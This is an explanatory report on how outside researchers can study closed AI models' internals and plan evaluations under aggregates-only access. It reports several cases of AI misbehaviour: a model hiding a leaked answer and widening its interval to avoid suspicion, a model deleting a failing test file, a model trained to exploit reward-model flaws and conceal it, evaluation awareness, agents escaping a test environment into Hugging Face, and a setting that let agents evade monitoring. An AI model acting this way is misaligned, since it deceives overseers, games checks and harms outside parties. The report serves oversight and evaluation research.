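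An average score is therefore reasonable evidence about a whole dictionary, but a high score for one feature may be luck. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several random samples and reporting how consistent the results are. They also found fuzzing unreliable under every change they tried. Paulo and colleagues had found that fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than detection did, but their comparison covered only 81 explanations, so it is weak support for relying on fuzzing alone.

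Outside researchers can also check a feature's proposed name without seeing any top examples. They write new texts that fit the name, and the job returns the share that activate the feature. This can show that a name is wrong, but it doesn't suggest a better one. *SAEExplainer* (2026) ran this test on a label from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues sparse features. The label described a feature as web development instructions, but texts written to match it didn't activate the feature at all. Texts written to match a narrower explanation, about the programming language Dart, strongly activated it.

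### Features too rare to report

A frequency of three in 10 million summarises 10 million tokens but depends on only three of them. A provider applying the minimum counts borrowed from official statistics would hide it. The provider has a reason to do this even when the text belongs to the researcher. Otherwise, the researcher could resubmit the dataset without one passage and see from the change in the count whether the feature had fired there.

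The rule hides rare features most often. If a feature fires independently once per million tokens on average, the chance of missing it completely in N million tokens is e^(−N). Three million tokens are therefore enough to see it at least once with 95 percent probability. In 10 million tokens it fires ten times on average, but there is a 46 percent chance that it fires fewer than ten times.

| Average firing rate | Tokens needed to see it once (95%) | Chance of a count below 10 in 10 million tokens | Tokens needed to reach a count of 10 (95%) |
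|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 million | Almost 0% | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million | 0.5% | 7.9 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 46% | 15.7 million |
| 1 in 2 million | 6 million | 97% | 31 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Almost 100% | 157 million |

If the provider counts distinct documents instead of tokens, as it should, the rule hides even more features. A feature that fires on average once per million tokens, but always twice in any document where it fires, would appear in only five documents on average, so the chance of hiding it would rise from 46 to 97 percent.

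Rare features make up a large part of a dictionary. In Paulo and colleagues' run on 10 million tokens, 30 percent of the features fired between 0 and 200 times. Van der Ben and colleagues used a much smaller sample and excluded 51 percent of their features for Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, because they required ten examples per feature. Safety researchers may care most about rare features, since requests for help with a weapon or signs of a hidden goal should be rare in ordinary text. Published labels can also be incomplete. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in a dictionary from the company Goodfire, and suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features.

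The rule can also hide a clear change between two versions of a model. Suppose a feature never fires before fine-tuning and fires 30 times afterwards. The difference has a z-score of 5.5, which is significant even after correcting for 65,536 tests. If the rule replaces the zero with "below 10", the true count could be as high as nine and the z-score as low as 3.4, which is not significant after the correction. The provider could instead apply the minimum to the two counts combined and have the code report only whether the difference passed the test.

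The best remedy is usually to choose text in which the feature should be common. If it fires once per 10,000 tokens in conversations about weapons, 157,000 tokens of such conversations give a 95 percent chance of reaching a count of ten. This requires some idea of what the feature represents. For the remaining features, the job can return the number that fired between one and nine times, so the researcher at least knows how many the rule has hidden.

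## Which questions need raw per-example activations?

A researcher can often get around a minimum count by choosing text in which a rare feature should be common. That doesn't help if the question is about one case or the researcher doesn't yet know what to count, as can happen when researchers want to explain a single incident, find a behaviour nobody has described, work out why a method failed, or apply a new method to old data. Somebody usually has to look at individual results, but they don't necessarily have to leave the provider's machines.

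### Explaining one incident

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report published with a new model), Anthropic describes a case of apparent cheating by an earlier version of the model. The model had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search query that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked number without mentioning the leak, and widened the confidence interval so that its answer wouldn't look suspicious.

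To find out whether the model wrote the broad query on purpose, Anthropic checked which sparse features fired at each point in the transcript. No concerning features fired while the model was writing the query, but features associated with cheating and privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared. Anthropic took this as a sign that the query was an accident.

The evidence depends on the order of events in one transcript. A count over thousands of transcripts could show that cheating features fire more often after leaks, but not whether the model wrote this query deliberately. Running the same task 1,000 times would only show how often the model writes such queries.

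Even full access doesn't settle the question, because the dictionary may have no feature for the relevant concept. In another transcript, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken. A tool that describes activations in words produced repeated references to grading, but Anthropic found no active sparse feature for grading. It suspects that the dictionary was too small to include one.

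### Tracing one answer through the model

A list of active features doesn't show which ones led to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to find this out, and each graph covers one output token on one prompt. In these graphs, the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the model's MLPs.

The code first runs the prompt through the model and records where each attention head attends. It then replaces the MLP outputs with the transcoder's approximations, adds an error term for whatever the features miss, and keeps the attention patterns fixed. On that prompt, this substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model. Without these adjustments, the best transcoder for a small test model matched the original model's next-token prediction on only half of the test prompts.

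The nodes of the graph are the active features at each token, the prompt's own tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

Here a_s is the source's strength on this prompt, and w is the summed weight of all direct routes from s to t, including those through attention heads. A feature's input is the sum of the edges into it. If a target has two sources, with strengths of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −0.3, the edges are 1.0 and −0.3, and the target's input is 0.7.

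Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the code prunes the graph. It works backwards from the output, dividing each node's influence among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their edges. Suppose the output receives an edge of 3 from feature X and 1 from feature Y, and half of X's input comes from feature Z. Then X has an influence of 0.75, Y has 0.25 and Z has 0.375. The code keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80 percent of the total influence, then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

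People do much of the remaining work. They read the texts on which each feature fires, label it, and group features with the same role on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and none of the automatic grouping methods they tried was good enough.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the Texas step, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

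Nearly everything in such a graph is specific to its prompt, including feature strengths and the routes through attention. Averaging graphs over similar prompts is difficult because the model may use different features for the same step. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. An average graph would therefore spread one step over many features, each with a small weight.

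The swap test is easier to run under an aggregates-only rule. A job could run it on 100 questions about different cities and return the share on which the answer changed to the new state's capital. But before writing the test, the researcher needs the hypothesis that the model identifies the city's state as an intermediate step, and a graph is one way to get it. The graph could come from a stand-in model, since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) provides software for tracing open-weight models. The researcher would still need to identify the corresponding features in the closed model.

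Losing access to these graphs matters less than the published examples suggest, because those examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For example, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it had recognised that 1945 was correct. That step happened through attention, which the method does not explain.

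### Putting an activation into words

Newer tools describe an activation in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two networks together, both starting from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

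A description is a per-example result, so all three output rules would block it. It is less than 500 tokens long, but the reconstructor can recover most of the variation from it. Outsiders wouldn't have the reconstructor, which is a retrained copy of the model's earlier layers, so the description would help them copy the weights much less than the activation itself would. It could still expose other secrets, such as what was in the training data.

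The verbalizer could also be wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared at several tokens. They also deleted individual claims to see whether the reconstruction got worse. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to check any one claim.

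These checks covered claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. A claim that the model suspected something can't be checked this way, so researchers use the descriptions as leads and look for other evidence. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the model attended more strongly to its earlier answer than to the tool's result. To repeat this investigation, an outside researcher would need both the descriptions and the attribution graph for that example.

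A related tool, the activation oracle, answers a question about an activation, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test. Yes-or-no answers are easy to count, which makes oracles convenient for aggregates-only research. But the question gives the oracle a hint about what to answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles whose scores changed by up to about 10 percent when the question was reworded, and which sometimes gave confident, made-up answers. A researcher who requests the share of "yes" answers should also request it for other wordings of the question, and for texts where the right answer is known.

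### Finding a behaviour nobody has described

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One answer was in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka and long before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

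Once the researchers had the idea, they counted references to each language in five transcripts. A job could run the same count on more transcripts and return only the totals. But a researcher who hadn't read the descriptions would have had little reason to count references to the user's supposed native language.

A more controlled experiment compares tools for finding a hidden motive. For an earlier auditing study, Marks and colleagues had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The training data included documents about an invented academic paper that listed 52 of these flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide this.

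Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate this model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded only if it found that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, and listing the model's odd behaviors wasn't enough.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding descriptions of activations | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
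| None | The agent could find the motive | No reliable improvement |
| Data from all training stages | The agent succeeded more often | No reliable improvement |
| Data from the first stage only, including the invented paper | No benefit, because search alone worked well | No reliable improvement |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of the activations throughout the answer. Some of these descriptions linked the chocolate to known flaws in reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

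The results depended on how the tools were trained. A verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues on the same model, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. Descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

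This is good evidence that access to internals can reveal a motive when nobody can search the training data, but it comes from one artificial model and a tool built by the same team. The team had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, because they thought the earlier rules gave too little. They checked the new grader against their own ratings of 22 reports.

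In some investigations, the training data is more useful than anything inside the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic struggled to find a clear relationship between how much a feature changed during training and how much it affected behaviour. In some cases, Anthropic traced unwanted actions to their source just by searching the training data for key phrases. An outsider who asks only for activations might miss this easier way to find the cause.

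The agent in the hidden-motive experiment was an AI system, so a provider could run such an audit without showing the descriptions to anyone. The provider would still have to release the agent's written finding, which isn't a summary statistic.

### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a good case for seeing how much inspecting individual examples adds. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, its safety results would be misleading. Researchers can read the suspicion if the model writes it down, but otherwise they have to study its activations.

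Anthropic measured both in simulated conversations with Mythos Preview, after removing those that openly mentioned testing. It applied a verbalizer to the token that opens each of the model's turns, and graded each description for signs that the model saw the conversation as a test. It also graded the model's written output. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, lists the full breakdown:

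| Sign of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the written output only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, compares unverbalised awareness in 6.5 percent of turns with verbalised awareness in 0.8 percent. The 0.8 percent excludes turns that showed both signs. With those included, the model put its suspicion into writing in 1.1 percent of turns, which is still far below 6.5 percent. Apollo Research tests models for deception and would benefit from deeper access, but the figures come from Anthropic.

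All five percentages, and much of the evidence supporting them, could leave the provider's machines. As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to 465 transcripts of its own staff using the model for coding. It found signs of awareness in the activations on seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 percent. Ordinary coding is a fairly easy comparison, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms may be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

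Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method in two other ways on Claude Opus 4.6. They rewrote the prompts for eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, although some differences were small enough to be chance. They also steered the model towards and away from awareness, and the measurements moved in the expected direction. Both tests compare rates, so an outside researcher could run them too. The results support using the method to compare conditions, but a measured rate of 20 percent doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time.

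Aggregate statistics can also show whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to this awareness in an earlier version of Mythos Preview, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests. Apollo Research reports that removing thoughts about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. That experiment required control over the model's reasoning, but no access to its activations.

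Inspecting individual examples was more important for deciding what to count. Anthropic published four transcripts that both the verbalizer and a separate probe had flagged. In one, a user asked a shopping assistant on an imaginary darknet market to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed the danger of nuclear proliferation, but did not mention a test. The verbalizer described the exchange as a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

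That phrase might reflect a suspicion or just describe what the conversation looks like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced much the same problem when designing their automatic grader, which had to separate direct references to a test from descriptions of a task's format. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97 percent of the time. The agreement rate could leave the provider's machines, but somebody had to read the descriptions to calculate it.

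The four published transcripts are useful illustrations, but they can't show how often the method is wrong. Anthropic chose them because two methods agreed, and the probe's score was among the top 5 percent in each case. Across all the transcripts, the two methods agreed only weakly.

### Finding out why a method failed

That weak agreement also shows why an aggregate is of limited use for diagnosis, since a low correlation indicates that at least one of the methods is unreliable but not which. Anthropic describes the probe as somewhat noisy. To check that judgement, an outside researcher would want to read cases where the methods disagree.

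Sometimes a quick look at the flagged transcripts is enough to explain a summary figure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of evaluation awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts. When they read the two transcripts, they saw that both were about designing evaluations. Someone who received only the 4 percent figure might have concluded that the method often raises false alarms on ordinary work.

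In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the verbalizer found awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. The method sampled only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long, so it could easily miss a brief remark. But when the researchers looked at tokens right next to such remarks, the descriptions there didn't mention awareness either. A remote job could repeat the measurement with more tokens to test whether the small sample explained the gap. It could also average over tokens near the remarks to test whether the verbalizer missed awareness there, if the researcher thought to ask for that.

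A summary statistic can show that an attribution graph has failed, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues studied a malware request disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Almost all of the graph's nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. A job could return the share of influence that comes from error terms on each type of prompt. From that, a researcher would know not to trust the graphs for disguised requests, but couldn't recover the missing steps.

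### Applying a new method to old data

Researchers can't break down an average after the provider deletes the individual results. If they receive only a mean patching effect and later learn of a better way to group the prompts, they have to run the job again.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their new method to transcripts of nine evaluations from the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic had suppressed evaluation awareness by different amounts. In six evaluations, the model showed almost no awareness even without suppression. In the other three, both measured and written awareness fell steadily as suppression increased. The original audit's average scores would not have been enough for this analysis, but the analysis produced a short list of rates.

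The provider doesn't always have to store activations to allow this. It can keep the transcripts, the exact version of the model and any steering directions, then recompute the activations. A million tokens of text takes up a few megabytes, compared with 16.4 GB for one layer's activations in the earlier example. Storing activations is more useful if the provider plans to retire the model.

### Reading results without exporting them

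These tasks require different kinds of access, but none of them necessarily requires raw activations to leave the provider's machines:

| Task | What somebody has to examine | What could be released afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one incident | Features, graphs or descriptions for that transcript | A written explanation |
| Find an undescribed behaviour | Individual texts or descriptions | The hypothesis, and rates that test it |
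| Diagnose a failed method | Cases where the method failed | The cause, and counts of each kind of failure |
| Re-analyse old data | Often nothing, if the new method returns rates | New aggregates |

An outside evaluator could examine the material in an environment that the provider controls, or a member of the provider's staff could examine it. Using staff protects more secrets but gives the outsider less independence. If Anthropic's staff had chosen which features to report in the database incident, an outsider could not have checked whether they had overlooked a suspicious one.

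Apollo Research wants external evaluators to receive intermediate activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, even if the model rarely mentions being tested. It argues that training can more easily teach a model to hide its suspicions than remove them from its activations. It also wants external evaluators to have the same access as a company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well. Apollo Research notes that the European Union's code of practice lists activations among the kinds of access that in-house evaluators may need, which supports part of this argument.

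The main argument against default access is the theft risk described earlier, because exported activations can help someone work out the weights. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *Model access for third-parties* supports wider access but accepts that some forms, especially fine-tuning, could also leak trade secrets or enable misuse. The commenter argues that the added risk could be small if far fewer outsiders than employees had access.

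The two sides are closer than they first appear. Apollo Research suggests that sensitive evaluations could take place in protected, isolated environments, and leaves the technical details to further research. If evaluators can read activations there but can't take them away, much of the theft argument no longer applies. Evaluators could still learn things a company might want to keep private. In the language-switching case, for example, a few descriptions led researchers to a mistake in Anthropic's training data.

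They would also have to agree on when access becomes the default. Apollo Research says evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present, so its condition would apply to nearly every evaluation of a frontier model. A provider might prefer to release awareness rates first and allow individual inspection only if those rates were well above the rates in ordinary use. That would limit how many people see the model's internals, but it would make access depend on a measurement that, in the blackmail test, missed suspicions the model had written down.

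## How can a study be planned when nobody outside can look at the raw data?

Researchers normally find many of their mistakes by looking at individual results. If only aggregates come back, they have to anticipate likely mistakes and build checks for them into the code. A sensible order is to write and debug the code on a stand-in model, settle the hypotheses, list every number the job will return, add diagnostics, run a small job, and then run the full one. Users of confidential government records have worked in much the same way for years.

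### Rehearsing on a stand-in

The US Census Bureau holds a file that links a household survey to tax and benefit records. Outsiders can develop their analysis on a downloadable synthetic version, in which values drawn from a statistical model replace the real ones. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, staff accept only programs that have run without error on the synthetic file. They run each program on the real records, check the output for disclosure risks and email the researcher what they approve. This takes at least seven business days, and staff process uploads only twice a month, so a small bug can easily delay a researcher by two weeks.

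The U.S. Census Bureau's *Guidelines for Requesting Results of Analysis on the Confidential Data*, written for an earlier version of the service, state that staff won't debug code. A program should keep running if one calculation fails, because what worked on the synthetic file may fail on the real one. Every statistic must come with a sample size, and a group with barely ten people in the synthetic file may have fewer in the real one. An interpretability researcher faces the same risk whenever a group depends on the model's behaviour. For example, "questions that the model answers correctly" might contain 300 prompts on the stand-in model and only six on the closed model.

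OpenMined and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried a similar procedure on an AI training dataset. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how an evaluator wrote a search and tested it on mock data with the same structure as EleutherAI's private dataset. EleutherAI then reviewed the code, ran it on more than 200,000 real documents and returned a summary. The evaluator was looking for text about three biological agents, chosen as harmless substitutes for dangerous ones.

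In these results, the number of documents a search returned did not indicate how many were relevant. The searches for influenza and for RSV, a respiratory virus, each returned 0.03 percent of the documents. But precision was 0.21 for influenza and 0.11 for RSV, so most of the hits were wrong in both cases. Precision was much higher, at 0.79, for the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. The team could calculate precision only because it already knew which documents were relevant, and nobody would know that in a real audit. OpenMined concluded that evaluators must measure how well a method works before they run it remotely.

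Researchers should rehearse an interpretability study on both the provider's mock model and an open-weight model. They can use the mock model to test whether the code will run, but its contents are made up, so a truth probe trained on them should score about 0.5, or chance, however good the method is. An open-weight model has learned from real text, so researchers can use it to test whether the method works.

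### Where a stand-in misleads

In *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, Stanley and Totty, who had both worked on the service, measured how well the Census Bureau's synthetic file predicts results from the real one. Of 94 regression estimates, 79 percent had the same sign in both files, and about 63 percent led to the same statistical conclusion. In another 33 percent, the synthetic file missed a relationship that was significant in the real records, and in only 4 percent did it show a false or reversed one. Descriptive figures such as averages were more reliable, with a median error of 8 percent, compared with 24 percent for regressions and other models.

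An open-weight model is probably a worse guide to a closed model than the Census Bureau's synthetic file was to the real records. The Bureau built its file from those records, whereas nobody fits an open-weight model to a closed one. The synthetic file also erred mainly by missing effects, and there is no reason to expect the same of an open-weight model.

Differences in architecture can break the code or change the result. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many MLPs, so code that reads one of them will get no data for most tokens. Even models with similar designs can differ. The dominant direction that distorted Delisle and Tan's measurements in Qwen was much weaker in Gemma, so a researcher who rehearsed the study on Gemma might never think to remove it.

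Wu and Wei found that scale affects how many labels a probe needs. A small stand-in model may also lack the ability under study, so a negative result on it is a poor reason to drop a hypothesis.

Code written for one tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can measure the wrong token when used with another. The second token from the end might be the last word of a sentence in one model and half of that word in another. It is safer to locate a token by the text it covers and count how often the code fails to find it.

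Software can also fail when it is moved to another machine. Stanley and Totty report that users' code often broke because a package was missing or versions conflicted. They suggest containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

### Fixing the hypotheses and listing the outputs

The researcher should write down the hypotheses before running the first job on real data. For the truth probe, the researcher might predict an accuracy above 0.8 in the middle layers on each of four topics, and name a result that would count against the hypothesis, such as a text-only classifier doing equally well. Stanley and Totty compare developing an analysis on synthetic data to writing a pre-analysis plan, because the researcher doesn't yet know the real results. They also suggest that limits on requests could make it harder to try analyses until one looks significant, though they don't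 measure this.

The next step is to list every number the job will return. Suppose the closed model has 40 layers of width 8,192, and the study uses 10,000 prompts and reads one token from each:

| Result | Numbers per layer | Numbers over 40 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1 | 40 |
| Accuracy on each of four topics | 4 | 160 |
| Positive control | 1 | 40 |
| Random-direction control | 1 | 40 |
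| Shuffled-label control | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 8 | 320 |

The code has to process far more numbers than it returns:

10,000 prompts × 40 layers × 8,192 entries = 3,276,800,000 raw values

That is about 3.3 billion, or roughly ten million for each of the 320 results. The moderate output rule would allow all of them. The strict rule would not, but averaging the results within the early, middle and late thirds of the model would reduce them to 24.

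The researcher should also ask for the sizes of the whole test set and the four topic groups (5 numbers), the count of missing values at each layer (40) and the spread of overall accuracy across repeated runs (40). These bring the total to 405. Another number is worth including only if its value could change the conclusion, since a longer list takes the provider longer to check.

### Diagnostics that replace looking

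Statisticians recognised this problem in remote query systems some time ago. As *Differentially private significance tests for regression coefficients* (2017) points out, a user may request a regression that fits the hidden data badly. The usual way to notice is to plot the residuals, which the user can't see, so statisticians have proposed special residual checks for such systems. A probe study needs its own set of checks:

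| Diagnostic | Result if all is well | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control: a probe for something the activations must contain, such as which of two words the model has just read | Close to 1, at least in early layers | The code reads the wrong token, or the labels don't match the prompts |
| Random directions: the average accuracy of 100 random directions in place of the trained one | Close to 0.5 | The two groups differ so strongly in some way that almost any direction separates them |
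| Shuffled labels | Close to 0.5 | The same statements appear in the training and test sets |
| Count of missing values | 0 | The code treats failed calculations as answers |
| Repeated run with the same settings | The same result, apart from rounding | The model has changed between jobs, or the calculation is unstable |
| Repeated runs with new random splits | A small spread | The result depends on which examples ended up in the test set |

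The positive control is the most useful of these when the main result is negative. If the truth probe and the positive control both score 0.5, the code is probably broken. If the positive control scores 0.99, the truth probe's low score is more likely to be a real finding. The control has to go through the same code as the main analysis, or it won't detect that code's faults. It can still miss mistakes such as reading layer 39 instead of layer 40, because both layers are likely to contain the word.

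Missing values can do damage without causing an error. Suppose a quarter of the activations contain a number too large for the computer's format, which makes the probe's score undefined. In Python, asking whether an undefined score is above zero gives the answer "no", so the code labels all of these statements false. If half of them are false, and the probe is right on 96 percent of the other statements, the reported accuracy is

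0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.845

This looks like a decent but unremarkable probe. A count of 2,500 missing values among the 10,000 prompts would reveal the fault at once.

The small job can test all of this with little compute. It might cover two layers and 400 prompts, half of them for testing, and return only the diagnostics. With 200 test prompts, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.5 is about 0.035, which is small enough to distinguish a working positive control from a broken one. The job also lets the provider's staff object to the format of the results before the full run. The researcher shouldn't reuse these prompts in the final test.

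### Choosing each query after seeing the last answer

Even a careful plan tends to change when results arrive. A researcher might ask how well each of 10,000 neurons separates true statements from false ones, combine the best into a classifier and test it on the same statements. That test would be unfair because the researcher used those statements to choose the neurons, even though each step seems reasonable.

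Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated the reuse of a test set with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. Its measured accuracy on the test set was over 63 percent.

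A rough calculation accounts for the extra 13 points. By luck alone, each chosen attribute has a correlation of about 0.015 with the labels in the test set. Across 500 attributes, this shifts the classifier's total score by an average of 7.5 towards the right answer. The score's standard deviation across examples is √500 ≈ 22.4, so the shift is a third of a standard deviation, enough to classify about 63 percent of the examples correctly.

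Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout, a test set that the researcher can query only through a program called Thresholdout. The program compares a result on the training set with the same result on the test set. If they are close, it returns the training figure, so the researcher learns almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test figure with some random noise added, and it can do this only a fixed number of times. With a threshold of 0.04, the program would usually return 0.71 for a probe that scored 0.71 in training and 0.69 on the test set, and roughly 0.50 for one that scored 0.63 and 0.50.

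This prevented the false result in the simulation, although Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their mathematical guarantee requires. The guarantee allows very many queries as long as few of them overfit, and it assumes the examples are independent draws from the same source. It protects against luck in the choice of test examples, but not against a shared shortcut such as statement length.

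Very short answers also reduce the danger. Dwork and colleagues show that if all earlier answers fit into k bits, the chance that the next result is misleading is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be on a fresh test set. With 2,000 fresh test statements, the chance that an accuracy is off by more than 0.05 is at most

2 × e^(−2 × 0.05² × 2,000) ≈ 0.00009

After ten yes-or-no answers, this limit rises by a factor of 1,024, to about 0.09. After 320 accuracies, it would be far above 1 and useless. This is the worst case, and the real risk is usually smaller, but it is still a good reason to request few numbers during exploration. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) follows this approach and returns only yes or no, whereas the reusable holdout can also return estimates.

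Official statisticians have proposed a similar service. *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021) describes two versions. Validation servers return an estimate from the confidential data, while verification servers report only how well a result from public data holds up. In *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (2017), Barrientos, Bolton and colleagues tried verification on the records of 3.5 million US federal employees. They looked for racial pay gaps in synthetic records, used verification to see which ones held up, and then repeated the analysis on the real records. The sequence worked as intended, but the team that designed it also acted as its users.

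An interpretability researcher could similarly submit a prediction from the stand-in model, such as "accuracy passes 0.8 before the halfway layer", and learn only whether it holds for the closed model, though even that answer reveals something. Lin and Reiter (2024), in *Differentially Private Verification of Survey-Weighted Estimates*, note that such comparisons leak information about the confidential records, and they add random noise to limit the leak. Like the noise in the cancer pilot, this noise protects individual records but not the model.

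Interpretability researchers often write their own prompts, which gives them an easier solution than any of these. They can explore with one set of prompts, then write a new set for the final job. A reusable holdout makes more sense when labelled cases are scarce, as with transcripts of real incidents.

### Letting somebody look without exporting anything

Some questions still require somebody to read individual cases. Here is what each way of doing this offers:

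| Who reads | Gain | Trust required |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's staff, on request | Quick for a few cases, and outsiders learn no extra secrets | The researcher has to trust the staff to read carefully and report unwelcome findings |
| Outsiders, on the provider's premises | They can follow up what they find and question the people who built the system | The provider has to trust them with secrets, and readers have to trust a report that the provider may have redacted |
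| An AI agent inside the provider's system | It can read far more than people can, and outsiders see only its report | Both sides have to trust the agent's reading, and the provider has to trust that the report won't leak anything |

Only slight evidence supports having a provider's staff read the raw data. In the training-data project, EleutherAI's staff inspected about 60 flagged documents before releasing a summary. This shows that a provider can check a small number of cases for confidentiality, but not that outsiders can rely on its interpretation of them. The project also showed why interpretation matters, because many of the relevant documents that the search missed were about products and reagents, and the recall figure could not have revealed this. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could release small samples in such cases.

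If a provider won't do that, the researcher can reduce the trust required. The code could randomly pick 20 of the probe's errors and 20 of its correct answers and mix them together. Staff would then answer a fixed list of questions about each case without knowing which group it came from, and the job would return the counts. This makes an awkward pattern harder to overlook, but only if the questions cover it.

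Outsiders have read much more on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually in the company's offices. In March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could let an agent's activity escape monitoring, and considered this very hard to discover without knowing the company's infrastructure.

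That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. When the first transcripts had gaps, they could ask how OpenAI had compiled them and request a fuller set. Someone working from aggregates might not have known that anything was missing. But the investigators couldn't query the model involved, and the transcripts probably lacked about 10 percent of the agents' activity.

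The terms of such visits vary a lot. In a separate pilot at OpenAI from July to August, METR and Redwood sent one researcher each. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both were accompanied and used devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Anthropic later gave six METR researchers better terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic can't block publication and can request redactions only in narrow categories. These include model architecture, so Anthropic might still ask to redact an interpretability finding that names layers or attention heads.

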